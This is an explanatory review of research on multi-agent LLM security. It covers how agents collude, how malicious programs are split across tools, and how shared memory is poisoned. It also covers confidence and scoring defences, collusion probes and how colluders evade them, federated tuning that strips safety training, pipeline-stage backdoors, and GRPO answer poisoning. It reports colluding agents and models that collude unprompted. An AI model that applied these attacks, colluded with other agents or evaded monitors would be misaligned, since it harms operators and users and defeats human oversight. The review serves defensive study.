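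In the collusion test, two of the four agents had secret instructions to work together towards a harmful result. The attack counted as successful only if both used their harmful tools. The researchers tried 50 cases with each of ten models and several ways of organising the team. In Magentic-One, a lead agent assigns the work; in Round Robin, agents take turns in a fixed order; and in Swarm, each agent chooses who goes next. The table shows averages over the ten models, with two other attacks for comparison.

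| Attack | What counts as success | Magentic-One | Round Robin | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two colluders | Both use a harmful tool | 4% | 13% | 3% |
| Two colluders | At least one does | 22% | 34% | 22% |
| Two agents that contradict each other | Harmful output or a failed task | 10% | 23% | 14% |
| One agent that gives false or useless output | Misleading output or a failed task | 44% | 47% | 47% |

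The results for one saboteur and two colluders can't show whether collusion adds to the danger of a single bad agent, because the saboteur had an easier goal. It only had to mislead the team or spoil the task, while the colluders both had to complete a particular action. The saboteur appears far more dangerous, but the colluders' attack looks between two and a half and eight times as successful if at least one of them, rather than both, has to complete the action.

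Collusion worked best in Round Robin, probably because every agent is certain to get a turn, whereas a lead agent might never call on one of the colluders. Success rates also varied widely between models. Kavathekar and colleagues summarise the range as 2% to 16%, but their detailed results run from 0% to 34%. The highest figure is for Llama 3.1 8B in Round Robin, where they also report that at least one colluder used its tool in only 20% of cases. That is impossible if both did so in 34%, so one of the two figures must be wrong or mislabelled.

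Agents refused to take part in at most 6% of collusion cases in each of these three arrangements. In most failed attacks, the agents went along with the plan but didn't complete it, so models that are better at carrying out long tasks might also be better at colluding.

Kavathekar and colleagues also tested an attacker that used no harmful tools itself and relied on persuading the other agents. It failed with every model, in every domain and every arrangement. They suggest that current agents resist attacks that depend on persuasion alone. That conclusion seems too broad, since one persuasive agent often changed honest agents' answers in Abedini and colleagues' debates. It may be harder to persuade an agent to take a harmful action than to abandon a correct answer, because the action conflicts with its job and perhaps with its safety training.

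### Pieces hidden in different agents' tools

A group can also carry out an attack when all its agents are honest. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Shadows*, divided a harmful program into pieces and hid them in tools that different agents used. A manager agent split each task among several sub-agents, and the attack then had four steps:

1. The attacker put an encrypted piece of the program into each of several tools.
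2. He gave the group a task that required the agents to use those tools. Each tool did its normal job but attached its piece to the result.
3. The agents stored the results, including the pieces, in their memories. One piece also picked up private data that an agent had passed to the tool.
4. After the agents had finished, the attacker collected the pieces from their memories, decrypted them and ran the program.

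The agents couldn't read the pieces and continued with their work. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the program ran and copied made-up private data to a file. They tested five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack succeeded 95% to 100% of the time on two sets of 100 tasks, and the agents' accuracy fell by at most five percentage points. On a set of harder tasks, the success rate was between 51% and 77%, because the agents often failed to complete the work that would have collected the pieces.

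Each piece of this attack is useless without the others, whereas the pieces of a split image trigger often work on their own. If an attack needs four pieces and the agents have an independent 80% chance of collecting each one, it succeeds 41% of the time. With a 99% chance for each piece, it succeeds 96% of the time. This helps explain why the attack depends so heavily on agents that follow instructions well.

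The attack almost never worked on ordinary tasks, even with the altered tools in place. Zhu and colleagues present this as an advantage for the attacker, because an ordinary user is unlikely to set off the program by accident. But it also means that the attacker has to give the group its task, in addition to supplying several tools, reading the agents' memories afterwards and running a program. An outsider who had corrupted only one tool could not do the rest.

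**Catching the attack in progress.** The pieces of the program reach the agents' memories while the agents are still working, so a monitor could stop the attack before anyone assembles the program. Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the attack in *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* to see how soon a monitor could detect it. They split the program into four pieces and used five open models with between 3 and 35 billion parameters. The agents worked either with a company database or with services for weather, news and geography.

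At least one piece entered memory in 981 of the 2,082 runs. The attack succeeded in 428 of these, or 44%, which is well below the original results. The success rate ranged from 15% for Qwen2.5 7B to 72% for Gemma 4 26B. It also varied with the kind of work. For Qwen3 4B, it was 84% with the online services and 19% with the database.

The researchers trained a simple classifier on measurements of the text in each run, such as how random it looked. The classifier checked the run after every step and flagged 99.5% of the successful attacks, usually at the first step, with a median of 12 steps left. It gave almost no warning before the first piece arrived, because until then an attacked run looks like any other.

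The classifier's false alarm rate depends on whether failed attacks count as false alarms. It flagged 1.1% of runs that contained no pieces, but 27.6% of all runs that ended safely, because many of those contained pieces that never formed a working program. The two rates imply that it flagged about four-fifths of these failed attacks. An operator would probably want to know about such attacks, so 1.1% is the more relevant figure for an uncompromised system.

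The detector relied mostly on two clues, that encrypted text looks random and that it makes a tool's output longer. To remove the first clue, the researchers replaced the encrypted text in the recorded runs with ordinary words that encoded the same program. They then retrained two kinds of detector, one that used the whole run so far and one that saw only the latest step. The table shows the share of successful attacks each detector caught when the target false alarm rate on runs without pieces was 1%.

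| Detector | Encrypted pieces | Pieces disguised as words |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run, with text length | 99.3% | 65.2% |
| Whole run, without text length | 99.5% | 44.4% |
| Latest step, with text length | 100% | 77.8% |
| Latest step, without text length | 93.7% | 30.4% |

A single step was usually enough to detect an encrypted piece, but not to determine what the program would do. Examining the whole run helped only when the piece could not be detected by its randomness or length, and even then the detector missed more than half of the attacks.

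The detector also worked poorly on an unfamiliar kind of task. When the researchers trained it on the online services and tested it on the database, it still ranked attacked runs as more suspicious than most safe ones, but it caught none of the attacks because its alarm threshold was wrong for the new kind of text. A language model trained on the full text of the runs adapted better. General safety monitors not trained on this attack were of little use. AgentDoG, which looks for unsafe behaviour, flagged 92% of all runs, attacked or not. The agents in an attacked run behave normally, so a behaviour monitor has little to detect.

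Early warning also requires a monitor that can keep the attacker from reading the agents' memories until the run has passed inspection. Fernandez Arias and colleagues assume the defender has this control. An attacker who could read the memories during the run could assemble the program as soon as the last piece arrived.

### Poisoned shared memory

Some groups of agents share a store of documents, notes or records of past tasks. An insider who can write to it can influence the group without joining a discussion. Fernandez Arias and colleagues review earlier attacks on the memories of single agents. In some, a few documents that contradicted the right answer were enough to mislead the agent. In others, the attacker altered a very small share of the agent's records of its past work and chose a phrase that would make the agent retrieve the altered records.

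Shared memory could extend the reach of such an attack. In a debate, an attacker has to repeat a false claim in each new discussion, and the others can see who made it. A false entry in shared memory can reach every agent that looks up the subject, even in later tasks after the attacker has left. If honest agents use the entry and save conclusions that support it, deleting the original no longer removes the error.

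A false claim stored in a group's shared memory has some of the persistence of a backdoor in a model's parameters, although an operator can inspect and delete stored text much more easily than parameters. Researchers can't measure how much sharing memory adds to an attack's effect by attacking single agents. They could instead give the same false claim to one group in a message and to another through shared memory, then count each group's wrong answers in later tasks.

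### Differences between the experiments

The success rates in these experiments range from a few per cent to 100%, but they measure different things in very different groups.

| Study | Agents | Dishonest agents | Main models | Harm measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 4 | 1 | GPT-4o | No agreement |
| Xie and colleagues | 2 to 6 in the test of team size | 1 | GPT-4o mini | Wrong answers, extra cost |
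| Bashir and colleagues | 5 | 4 | Llama 3.3 70B | Any wrong prescription |
| Kavathekar and colleagues | 4 | 2 | Ten models, including GPT-4o | Harmful use of tools |
| Zhu and colleagues | Manager and 3 or 4 others | None, but altered tools | GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three others | Stolen data |

The experiments differ most in their share of dishonest agents. According to the Byzantine generals result, a group of four exchanging unsigned messages can tolerate one traitor. The number game of Sun and colleagues was within this limit, but TAMAS, with two colluders among four agents, was beyond it. The doctor had no honest adviser, and its only protection was its own medical knowledge. A more realistic test would mix honest and colluding assistants and raise the number of colluders one at a time.

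None of these studies isolates the effect of coordination. That would require comparing two groups with the same number of dishonest agents and the same instructions, except that the agents in one group push a common answer and those in the other act separately. The benefit of collusion might come mostly from having more attackers, as it did with split image triggers. In a vote, however, a shared wrong answer has a clear advantage, because it can win without a majority if the honest agents are divided.

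Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones could make attacks either harder or easier. A more knowledgeable doctor agent might be harder to talk out of the right drug. But attacks that require agents to complete a series of steps seem to work better with more capable models. The hidden program failed more often when agents struggled with their tasks, and colluders in TAMAS usually failed even though no agent refused to help. An older model's failure to carry out an attack is therefore weak evidence that a newer one would fail too.

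## Tests of defences for groups of LLM agents

Colluders can win a majority vote, so some defences replace it with a rule that favours better answers. Others check answers against facts from outside the group or look for signs of collusion.

### Voting by confidence

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*, propose CP-WBFT, in which confidence matters more than the number of supporters:

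1. Each agent answers the question and receives a confidence score from 0 to 1.
2. It looks at the scores of the agents it can communicate with and adopts the answer of one that is more confident.
3. The group picks the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

Suppose two agents answer "1" with confidences of 0.40 and 0.60, and a third answers "2" with 0.80. The first two switch to "2". Even if they didn't, "2" would win, because the average confidence for "1" is only 0.50.

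In one version, agents state their own confidence, and in the other, a probe estimates it. The probe is a small classifier that Zheng and colleagues trained to predict whether an answer was correct, using the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it writes).

CP-WBFT reportedly works when six of seven agents, or 85.7%, are faulty. With the probe, the group chose the right answer every time in every network tested, on school maths and a safety task. But the "malicious" agents were just weaker models. In the probe tests, the honest agent was Llama 3.1 8B and the other six were Llama 3 8B. The researchers chose ten questions per task that stronger models tended to get right and weaker ones wrong. The faulty agents didn't collude, adapt to the defence or lie about their confidence.

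Many of the faulty agents' answers were correct. In one maths test in which the agents stated their confidence, 70% of the seven agents' first answers were correct. Even if the one honest agent was always right, the six faulty ones must have been right 65% of the time.

The result therefore doesn't overturn the Byzantine generals bound of two traitors among seven, which covers participants that can lie in any way. No agent can state a higher confidence than an attacker that claims 1.00, so stated confidence can't guarantee protection against even one liar. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* reports a re-test with one such attacker among seven agents. On 30 commonsense questions, the agents' average accuracy fell from 69% to 14% when all of them could communicate.

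The probe version is harder to fool this way, but it needs a trusted party to read every agent's activations, because an attacker who runs his own agent could report any score. Zheng and colleagues also didn't test an agent that knows the right answer and deliberately gives a wrong one. Their probes judged correctness with 84% to 95% accuracy, so the perfect group results on ten selected questions may not carry over to others.

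### Scoring answers without a leader

In some systems, a leader proposes an answer and the other agents vote on it. A dishonest leader can waste a whole round, and voters may accept a mediocre proposal when a better answer exists. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, remove the leader:

1. Worker agents answer the question without seeing one another's work.
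2. Evaluator agents score each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts or contains faulty logic.
3. The evaluators exchange scores through a protocol that prevents anyone from sending different scores to different recipients.
4. Each evaluator combines the scores for each answer with the geometric median, and the answer with the highest total wins.

The system, DecentLLMs, assumes an honest majority among both workers and evaluators. It got 71 of 100 difficult multiple-choice questions right, compared with an estimated 64 and 50 for two leader-based systems. The researchers didn't run those systems for this comparison, but assumed that the leader would propose an answer about a third or half of the way down the evaluators' ranking. The comparison therefore mostly shows that the top-ranked answers were better than the middle-ranked ones. Many of the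 evaluators were also much stronger models than the workers, and might have done as well by answering the questions themselves.

The test of collusion used a single question. Eight honest evaluators scored ten answers, one of which came from a dishonest worker. The colluding evaluators gave that answer 100 and the others 0. A correct answer won when there were up to six colluders but lost when there were seven, although honest evaluators were still the majority.

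The published scores suggest that the geometric median was partly responsible. With seven colluders, an ordinary median of each answer's total score would have given the best right answer 66 and the colluders' answer 39. The geometric median handles all five criteria at once, so honest evaluators who disagree about the criteria pull it in slightly different directions and partly cancel out, while the colluders all pull it the same way.

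The dishonest answer was also easy to spot, since the researchers made such answers by inserting advertisements and changing numbers. No honest evaluator gave it more than 39. A plausible wrong answer would need much less help from colluders, so the number of colluders a scoring system can withstand depends on how convincing their answer is. On the same question, an honest worker's wrong answer scored 83, higher than two of the five right answers. If a single colluding evaluator had given that wrong answer 100 and the other answers 0, its ordinary median would have been 85, compared with 84 for the best right answer.

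### Filtering neighbours' answers

Self-Anchored Consensus, or SAC, has each agent judge the others' answers for itself. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* sets out the procedure:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It receives its neighbours' answers and scores those too, ignoring any confidence they claim.
3. It considers only the neighbours that scored below its own answer, and discards up to F of the lowest. F is the number of unreliable neighbours the designer plans for.
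4. It writes a new answer after reading its old one and the answers it kept, along with their scores.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose F is 3 and an agent gives its own answer a score of 0.7. If its neighbours score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it discards the last three and keeps the 0.6. If they all score above 0.7, it discards nothing.

SAC assumes that each reliable agent has at most F unreliable neighbours, including honest agents that often make mistakes, and that the network stays connected after filtering. To ensure the network stays connected, SAC requires that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside its own group. Seven agents that can all communicate with each other meet this condition for F = 3. If they split into groups of three and four, each agent in the smaller group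 has four neighbours outside it. No network of seven agents can meet the condition for F = 4. Anand and Pappas also found that a filter based only on neighbours' messages improved agreement on networks that met a similar condition.

Under these assumptions, every answer a reliable agent keeps scores at least as high as the worst answer from a reliable agent. High-scoring answers can still be wrong. If the agent's model scores a correct answer 0.4 and a wrong one 0.6, the filter favours the wrong one. The guarantee can also fail for a weak agent. An agent that scores its own answer 0.1 will keep an attacker's answer that scores 0.2, even if all the answers from reliable agents score 0.9.

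The researchers compared SAC with the stated-confidence version of CP-WBFT. Each group had seven agents, four of them strong and honest. The attackers sent wrong answers from a weaker model and claimed full confidence. The table shows the strong agents' accuracy after six rounds when all the agents could communicate with one another.

| Test | Attackers | Before discussion | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
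| MATH-500 | 1 | 68% | 47% | 72% |
| Commonsense questions | 1 | 53% | 38% | 56% |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 1 | 74–78% | 0% | 67% |
| HMMT 2025 (competition maths) | 3 | 100% | 10% | 93% |

SAC limits the damage, but a majority vote without discussion would sometimes do better. In the last test, all four honest agents, running GPT-5.6 Sol, started with the right answer to every question, so a vote on those first answers would have beaten the three attackers every time. SAC's group answer was right 93% of the time. SAC is more useful when some honest agents are weak. On MATH-500, it raised the weak agents' accuracy from 42% to 55%.

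SAC also needs many model calls. A group of n agents makes n(1 + 2T) calls over T rounds, so seven agents make 91 calls in six rounds, compared with seven for a silent vote. The attack wasn't designed to target SAC, where claiming false confidence is pointless because no agent takes the claim into account.

### Checking against an outside standard

All these rules depend on the group's own judgement. An outside check uses something the colluders don't control, such as a set of tests for a program or a calendar that shows whether someone is free.

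Suppose a share p of the group's proposed answers are right, and the verifier accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. The share of accepted answers that are right is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If colluders have reduced p to 40%, a verifier with a = 0.95 and b = 0.05 raises the share of correct answers among those it accepts to 93%. If the verifier instead makes the same mistakes as the group and accepts 80% of wrong answers (b = 0.8), the share rises to only 44%. When a and b are equal, the share doesn't change. A verifier therefore needs to be good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't have to be better than the group at finding them.

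Colluders also choose which wrong answers to submit. A verifier that accepts 5% of ordinary mistakes may accept every mistake of one kind, and colluders who discover this can submit only that kind. Repeated attempts also help them, because if each wrong answer has an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one of ten will pass about 40% of the time.

Using another language model as the verifier is risky because models share many errors. Jo and Park's honest evaluators came from four companies, but together they rated a wrong answer above two right ones. The verifier that protected the doctor agent in the previous section avoided this problem only because it had the answer key.

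Checking individual claims can be easier than checking a whole answer. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested colluders who spread false claims, such as that a colleague was away all week, while a team scheduled meetings. In most networks, belief in the claim grew roughly in proportion to the number of colluders repeating it. The researchers recommend checking such claims against shared records instead of trusting messages, and report that this significantly reduced collusion. The check only works if colluders can't alter the records, so it would fail against the poisoned shared memory described earlier. Some decisions, such as which of two good research proposals to fund, may have no record to consult.

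### Auditing agents for collusion

Colosseum's main purpose is to measure how readily models collude. It uses tasks with a score that researchers can calculate, such as assigning software work or transferring hospital patients:

1. Some of the agents get a private channel, and sometimes instructions to pursue their own interests.
2. After the agents have acted, the auditor calculates each one's regret, which is how much better it could have done if the others' choices had stayed the same.
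3. The auditor subtracts the coalition's average regret from the other agents' average. A positive result means that the coalition came out ahead.
4. A language model, GPT-5.4 in most tests, reads the messages and rates them for collusion from 0 to 5.

The last two steps can give different results. Some agents wrote messages planning to collude but didn't act on the plan, and some coalitions gained an advantage without sending any suspicious messages. The table shows how many of 19 models changed when two agents got a private channel.

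| Instructions to the pair | Coalition's advantage rose | Collusion rating rose by 1 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Maximise the pair's joint reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The first row, in which 11 of 19 models showed a rise, is weak support for Nakamura and colleagues' claim that models collude unprompted. A rise of any size counted. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 11 models would show a rise about a third of the time, and at least 15 would about 1% of the time. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having another way to communicate.

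To run the audit, an operator must know who is in the coalition and what a good outcome would be. The operator could therefore use it to compare models before deployment, but not to detect unknown colluders in a live system. The audit can also show which agents need the closest supervision. In the hospital tests, coalitions achieved their aims more reliably if they included the agent that controlled shared resources.

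### Detecting collusion from activations

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) look for collusion inside the models, because colluders can hide their plans in ordinary-looking messages. They train a probe on the activations of honest and colluding agents, apply it to each agent and combine the scores into one for the group. This might mean taking the highest score or comparing the most suspicious agents with the rest. They found that no way of combining the scores was best in every case, partly because the number of colluding agents is unknown. Among ten agents, there are 1,013 possible colluding groups of two or more.

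The researchers trained their probes on simulated committee meetings and tested them on games of blackjack in which agents secretly signalled information about the cards. The best method for each of four models achieved an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen colluding group scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 colluding games when it read only the messages and was given examples of collusion from the committee meetings. The probes worked less well when agents colluded without being instructed to.

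In those training data, only the colluders had been instructed to collude. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, suspected that the probes were detecting the instructions rather than the agents' decisions. They simulated 2,500 committee episodes, some of which included agents that were told to collude but refused. The published probe method couldn't distinguish these agents from colluders (AUROC 0.46). Their version of another detector, AcMAS, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

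A probe also trained on refusers separated them from colluders perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instructions from the agents' input. Testing after the committee had voted inflated other results. At that point, a rule that only checked for votes supporting the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.99, but it detected nothing before the vote.

A high AUROC is also a poor guide to how often a monitor raises false alarms. The next table shows how many collusion attempts Mohsin and Rahman's monitors caught when 1% of honest episodes set off a false alarm.

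| Monitor | Attempts caught |
|---|---|
| Reader of the agents' public positions | 5% |
| Probe trained on agents' free choices to collude or refuse | 45% |
| Live alarm that mostly detects the instructions | 93% |

The first monitor did badly because in 57% of attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the group's preferred option before the vote. Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high if collusion is rare. Suppose collusion occurs in one of every 1,000 discussions. In 100,000 discussions, the probe in the second row would catch 45 of the 100 attempts and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alarms would be real. The false-alarm rate can also rise when the wording of the agents' prompts changes.

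Detecting the instructions is still useful, because an operator who didn't write them would want to know that somebody had put them in an agent's prompt, whether or not the agent obeyed. But detection can't show which agents obeyed them. Probes may also catch colluders that have no such instructions. When Mohsin and Rahman trained the goal into the agents' weights, probes identified these agents with an AUROC of 0.995.

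Colluders may be able to lower the scores a probe gives them. Mohsin and Rahman describe an experiment by Das and colleagues in which colluders knew that a probe was monitoring them. With a fixed alarm threshold, the probe detected fewer of them, although its AUROC hardly changed. This can happen if, for example, honest agents score 0.3 and colluders drop from 0.9 to 0.6. The colluders still score higher than the honest agents, but they no longer trigger an alarm set at 0.7.

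### Attackers who know the defence

The defences have different drawbacks and require an operator to trust different parties. The table leaves out Colosseum, which measures collusion before deployment.

| Defence | Dishonest agents it can handle | Extra model calls | Trusted party | Test against an attacker who exploits the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-WBFT, stated confidence | None that lie about confidence | None | Not for the scores | Failed with one attacker |
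| DecentLLMs | Six colluders against eight honest evaluators in the one test, with an obviously bad answer | One per evaluator | None during a run | Colluding evaluators, but a crude answer |
| SAC | Up to F neighbours | Two per agent per round | None during a run | None |
| Outside check | Any number, if the check is sound | None, or one per check by a model | Whoever controls the check | Depends on the check |
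| Activation probe | Any number in principle | None | Whoever reads the activations | Warned colluders evaded it more often |

DecentLLMs and SAC need no trusted party while they run, but somebody has to control who joins, or one attacker could overwhelm either defence with Sybil identities. An activation probe is also impractical in an open network, because each owner would have to give the monitor access to their model's internal activations.

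Attackers who adapt have usually done better than those who don't. The trust scores described earlier made some groups more vulnerable once an attacker learned to behave well during the warm-up. SAC also has an obvious weakness to test. An attacker could write 100 wrong answers, score them with the same model the honest agents use, and send only the highest-scoring one. If several colluders sent versions of that answer, the honest agents would see what looked like independent support for it.

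## Experiments on language models that several parties train or assemble

A language model with billions of parameters is expensive to train and slow to send over a network, so parties who build one together usually share less than the whole model. They may exchange small add-on modules, hold different layers of one model, or send each other written answers to learn from. They may train separate models and merge them at the end. What they share determines what a dishonest party can corrupt and what the others can check.

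### Adapters and federated instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a language model on pairs of instructions and good responses. In federated instruction tuning, each client does this with its own data and usually trains only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. LoRA, a widely used kind of adapter, leaves each large weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin ones. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while the two thin matrices at rank 32 have 4,096 × 32 entries each, about 262,000 in total, so the client sends 1.6% as many numbers. The server combines the adapters like any other updates.

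In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) showed that malicious clients can use federated instruction tuning to undo a model's safety training. They simulated ten clients, three of them malicious, and three of the ten took part in each round. Honest clients trained on ordinary conversations. Malicious clients trained on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, and did not enlarge their updates. The resulting model answers harmful requests from anyone, without a trigger, so the attack isn't strictly a backdoor.

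The table shows what share of the responses to harmful requests a classifier judged safe. The malicious clients used either published examples or examples that another language model wrote.

| Server's method | Published examples | Generated examples |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 66% | 66% |
| Plain average | 26% | 11% |
| Median | 24% | 14% |
| Trimmed mean | 26% | 10% |
| FoolsGold | 25% | 12% |
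| Krum | 28% | 17% |
| Plain average, then safety training | 84% | 83% |

According to Ye and colleagues, the filters fail because honest and malicious clients both teach the model to answer directly and in detail, only on different subjects. When they compared the updates of ten clients, four of them malicious, the honest and malicious updates did not form separate groups, and Krum gave two honest clients a weight of zero.

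The main test was also unusually hard for the filters. With three updates per round, Krum's guarantee covers no attackers and the median's covers one, but about 18% of rounds would contain two or three. The small rounds can't fully explain the filters' poor results, since the updates of all ten clients also looked alike. Ye and colleagues report that no existing filter helped by more than four percentage points. Their tables show slightly larger gains when measured with the classifier, and gains of up to 15 points when measured with a cruder check for standard refusal phrases.

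The last row of the table shows the results of their own defence. After the final round, the server trains the combined model for 500 steps on 1,000 examples, some pairing harmful requests with refusals and the rest pairing ordinary instructions with helpful answers. This made the model safer than it would have been without an attack and hardly changed its helpfulness. The method works well here because the server knows which requests reveal the damage, whereas it would not know the trigger of a backdoor.

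### Honest clients with poisoned data

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without joining the federation. Many clients train on text from public websites or outside suppliers, and an attacker who poisons a popular source reaches every client that uses it. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) tested this with ten honest clients that tuned 7-billion-parameter models to answer factual questions. The trigger was either a common adverb or a rare string of letters. They measured attack success as the share of questions containing the trigger that the model answered with the attacker's chosen output.

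When 10% of the training data was poisoned, the attack's success rate was 93% to 99.5%, depending on the model, the questions and the trigger. With only 2% poisoned and spread evenly over all the clients, the rate was still above 70%. When four of the ten clients held poisoned data at a ratio of 10%, the rate was a little above 60%. Even if that ratio refers only to those four clients' data, 4% of all the examples were poisoned, double the share in the 2% test. Spreading the poisoned data over all the clients therefore seems to have been more effective than concentrating it in a few.

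Krum and FreqFed, which looks for unusual frequency patterns in updates, kept the attack's success rate near zero as long as fewer than half the clients had poisoned data. Above half, every defence failed. Zhao and colleagues call existing defences fundamentally ineffective against this threat, which is too strong given how well two of them did below that limit. But the limit is easier to exceed here than in an ordinary attack, because half the members of a federation might well download the same poisoned dataset, and that takes less effort than taking over half of them.

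Krum may have done better here than against Ye and colleagues' attack because all the poisoned examples demanded one fixed output, which would push the affected updates in the same distinctive direction. Zhao and colleagues measured how much of each combined update lay in that direction. This component rose quickly, peaked, and shrank once the model had learned the backdoor. Affected clients then had little left to learn from the poisoned examples, and their updates looked normal. A filter therefore has its best chance early in training.

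*ProtegoFed* (2026) defends federated instruction tuning by filtering the training examples instead of the updates. In one of the paper's tests, ONION, an older filter that removes words that look out of place, cut accuracy on ordinary questions from 46% to 10%, while *ProtegoFed* left it at 45%. Filtering examples protects honest clients from bad data, but malicious clients can skip it. *FedGraph* (2026), which proposes a new aggregation rule for this setting, still describes backdoors in federated fine-tuning as underexplored.

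### A party that holds only the middle of the model

In pipeline parallelism, each party holds a different group of the model's layers, called a stage. The first stage processes the text, and each stage sends its activations to the next. Gradients then pass back through the stages in reverse order, and each party uses them to update its own layers.

*Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (2023) tested sabotage by a single stage, which reversed the sign of the activations it passed forward or sent random noise on the way back. An operator can notice such an attack because the model's performance drops. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, planted a backdoor that doesn't have this effect. They divided the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B into four stages and gave the attacker the second one. He couldn't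 read the prompts or the model's answers, and the parties were training the model on conversations about finance. The attack had three steps:

1. Before the joint training, the attacker downloaded the same base model and trained only the four layers he would later control. This private copy answered harmful requests if the prompt ended with a trigger word and refused otherwise.
2. He subtracted the base model's parameters from those of his copy. The difference, v, is the change that creates the backdoor.
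3. During the joint training, he added a tenth of v to his stage every 25 steps, ten times in all.

After 250 steps, the attacker's stage contained all of v as well as whatever it had learned about finance. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, classified the finished model's answers as unsafe for 94% of harmful requests with the trigger, compared with 20% for a model trained without the attacker. The error on ordinary finance data was almost the same with and without the attack.

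Ersoy and colleagues then gave the model further safety training, and the backdoor still worked for just over 60% of harmful requests. When the attacker instead added all of v at the start, the safety training erased the backdoor. Adding v gradually therefore made the backdoor more durable as well as harder to notice.

These results come from one small model and one dataset, with the best of several injection schedules and without any defence designed to stop the attack. The attacker also has to know which layers he will hold, or prepare a separate v for every possible stage. Aggregation rules such as Krum can't help if nobody else holds the same layers, because the operator has no other copy to compare with the attacker's. The operator could give each stage to several parties and compare their parameters. Colluders would then need a majority of the copies of one stage, which is easier to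 get than a majority of all participants if each stage has only a few copies.

### Sharing answers in reinforcement learning

Some groups train language models by sharing only text. Each party, or node, uses its own copy of a model to answer questions, sends the answers to the others, and then trains its copy on all the answers. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) studied attacks on this process when the nodes use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method for improving a model's reasoning.

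In GRPO, several answers to the same question form a group. A simple program gives each answer a reward, typically 1 if the final result is right and in the required format, and 0 otherwise. The method then calculates each answer's advantage:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose four answers get rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. Then μ and σ are both 0.5, so the two right answers have an advantage of +1 and the two wrong ones −1. Training makes every token in the right answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. If someone inserts an irrelevant phrase into a right answer, training reinforces the phrase along with the arithmetic, because the method applies a single advantage to the whole answer.

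The advantage of a right answer depends on how many others are right.

| Right answers out of four | Advantage of each right answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | +1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 |
| 4 | 0 |

An attacker who can supply right answers therefore has the most influence early in training, when the honest models usually get the question wrong. Blagoev and colleagues also worked out what share of a group's answers an attacker should poison. If all the honest answers are wrong and a share p of the group is poisoned but right, the total push towards the poisoned text is p times the advantage, or √(p(1 − p)). This is greatest when half the answers are poisoned, at 0.50, but it is still 0.43 for a quarter and 0.22 for a twentieth.

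The nodes can divide the work in two ways. In the "horizontal" arrangement, every node contributes some of the answers to each question, so an attacker's share of each group of answers equals their share of the work. In the "vertical" arrangement, each node chooses its own questions and writes all the answers to them. An attacker can then fill half of a group with correct but poisoned answers and the other half with nonsense, which pushes the model toward the poisoned answers as strongly as possible.

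### Four attacks with one malicious node in four

The main experiments used four nodes, one of them malicious, and models with 1.5 billion parameters. The nodes trained for 100 iterations on school maths or on maths problems that they had to solve by writing a program. The researchers repeated each experiment five times and measured how often the honest models' own answers showed the malicious behaviour.

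| Attack | What the attacker does | Arrangement | Effect on honest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Puts the phrase "Hail to the Thief" into the reasoning | Horizontal | In nearly 100% of answers within 40 iterations |
| Maths | Writes that 2 + 2 or 2 × 2 is 5 | Vertical | About 90% success |
| Code | Imports a software library that an attacker could own | Horizontal | Just over 50% success |
| Length | Submits the longest right answer out of 80 attempts | Vertical | Answers more than twice as long |

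The maths attack works like a backdoor with a natural trigger, since it affects only questions that involve two and two. The attacker changes only that equation and keeps the correct final result, so his answer still earns the full reward. Honest models that learn the false equation often carry the 5 into their final answers, and their accuracy on such questions fell sharply. This drop might not show in their overall accuracy, because most questions don't contain the trigger.

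The code attack could be the most dangerous in practice because the library can be harmless during training, and its owner can add malicious functions after people have started using the model. But it was the least successful attack, partly because the honest models often didn't need the library to solve problems. It also noticeably lowered the rewards those models earned during training.

The attacks also worked without an answer key, when the attacker had his model attempt each question many times and treated its most common answer as correct. They also worked on models with 3 billion parameters, though most took longer, as the advantage formula predicts for models that get more questions right on their own. When the attacker contributed a very small share of the answers, the text attack failed in the horizontal arrangement, but the maths attack hardly weakened in the vertical arrangement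 because he still controlled every answer to the questions he had picked.

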